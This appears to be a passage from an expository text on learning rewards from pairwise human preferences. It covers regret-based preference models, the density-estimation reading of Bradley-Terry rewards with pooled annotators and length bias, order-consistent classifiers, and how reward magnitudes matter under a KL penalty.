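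value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the greatest total reward obtainable from it.

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 on arrival. Two clips start with the van five steps from its destination. It drives two steps closer in the first and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 choice. The starting position is worth 45, and the final positions are worth 47 and 43. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

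Knox and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid of roads with a similar van. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They taught participants these amounts, let them drive the van, and then showed each 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

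The average loss on preferences not used for fitting was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, with one scaling factor learned for each model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for a participant's actual choice. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, but regret improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as summed reward does.

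With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards fitted under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually kept a small advantage. This comparison may understate the difference, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data to help the summed-reward model. Without those data, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

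Under the summed-reward model, rewards that lead to different behaviour can also predict the same choices. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the van example, however, the reward for each step would change from −1 to 1, and the best strategy would be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the regret model always recovers rewards that lead to the same best behaviour as the true ones.

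The proof assumes that people choose by regret, which requires them to recognise good decisions. The participants had learned the rules and payoffs, but annotators judging a robot or software agent may know much less about what the best behaviour would be. The regret model also requires an estimate of each position's value, which takes a lot of computation for complicated tasks.

The summed-reward and regret models are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one complete answer. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start from the same position and run to the end of the task, as long as actions have predictable results. The choice of model matters when annotators judge part of a longer process, such as one turn of a conversation or a few steps by an agent. If they judge these steps by regret and a developer fits summed rewards, the learned numbers will reflect how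 good each decision was compared with the best alternative. Treating those numbers as immediate payoffs and adding future rewards would count the future rewards twice.

### A reward as a probability distribution

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, by Dumoulin and colleagues, offers another interpretation of the fitted reward. It assumes that an annotator has an implicit *preference distribution* p*, which gives every possible answer a probability, and that she chooses A over B with probability

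p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with probabilities as the strengths, so the fitted reward is the logarithm of p* plus a constant. If p* describes the answers she would like to receive, a developer could train a chatbot to produce answers with those probabilities instead of searching for the answer with the highest reward.

The interpretation fails when two people's answers are pooled. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model fitted to their combined choices, with no record of who made them, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. In a simplified version with equal numbers of each type of annotator, the first type ranks the drinks iced, lukewarm, hot, and the second ranks them in reverse. The choices between each pair then split 50–50, so all three drinks get the same reward,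 and a system that follows the fitted distribution serves lukewarm coffee a third of the time. The correct mixture of the two preference distributions would hardly ever include it. A test of fit would not reveal the problem, because Bradley-Terry reproduces all three 50–50 splits exactly.

The same thing happened with language models. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators, one who preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and one who preferred 30 to 50. A language model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's own distribution would. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on text.

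Length causes a further problem because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the text grows. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a text of 10 tokens is 1,024 times as probable as one of 20. An annotator who chose in proportion to probability would nearly always pick the shorter text. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this with a model trained only on long sentences, which favoured short sentences over long ones 97% of the time. When they raised each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens, to adjust for length, the figure fell to 5%.

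In human preference data, annotators tend to favour longer answers slightly, so the unadjusted rule describes their choices poorly. The error comes from treating an answer's strength as the probability that someone would write it. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this, since its strengths can be any positive numbers.

### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, defend reward models against some of these objections. They argue that a reward model only needs *order consistency*, ranking answers in the same order as the true reward, and doesn't have to predict choice probabilities accurately. Squaring every positive reward, for example, would make the predicted probabilities wrong but still rank the best answer first.

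If only the order of the answers matters, other methods may do as well as Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues label each answer as a winner or a loser and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that answer alone. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two data sets. In each test, a language model wrote 500 answers to a prompt, the trained reward model picked one, and a published reward model, standing in for the true reward, scored the choice. The classifiers generally picked better answers, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong.

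The simulated annotators in the noise tests followed the Bradley-Terry model, so misspecification can't explain that model's weaker results. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how well either method works when preferences are circular or the population is divided. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win against a typical opponent, which is essentially the answer's Borda count. The problems of the mild majority and the strong minority would therefore also apply to the classifier.

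The theory also assumes that a true order exists and that annotators are more likely to order two options correctly when the reward difference between them is larger. Circular preferences and an even split between opposed groups have no true order to recover. In the example where the majorities are correct but the ranking is wrong, a true order exists, but annotators choose A over C less often than they choose B over C, even though A is better than B.

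A reward that ranks every outcome correctly is enough to pick the best of 500 answers, but it may not be enough to choose between gambles. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. If the win is 11, the risky action is better by 0.5 on average. If it is 9, the safe one is better by 0.5. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. An annotator who always prefers the better outcome reveals only this order, so her choices can't determine which action is better. A system that trains to maximise its average reward over uncertain results faces this problem constantly.

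Magnitudes also matter when developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from the original model. A common method subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence between the two. As Dumoulin and colleagues recount, the best possible chatbot then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / k)

where k is the weight of the penalty. With k = 1, an answer that leads another by 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before, and one that leads by 3 becomes 20 times as likely. Stretching the rewards therefore changes the chatbot's behaviour even though the ranking stays the same. A developer can correct a uniform stretch by changing k, but no single value of k corrects rewards that are too far apart for some pairs and too close for others.
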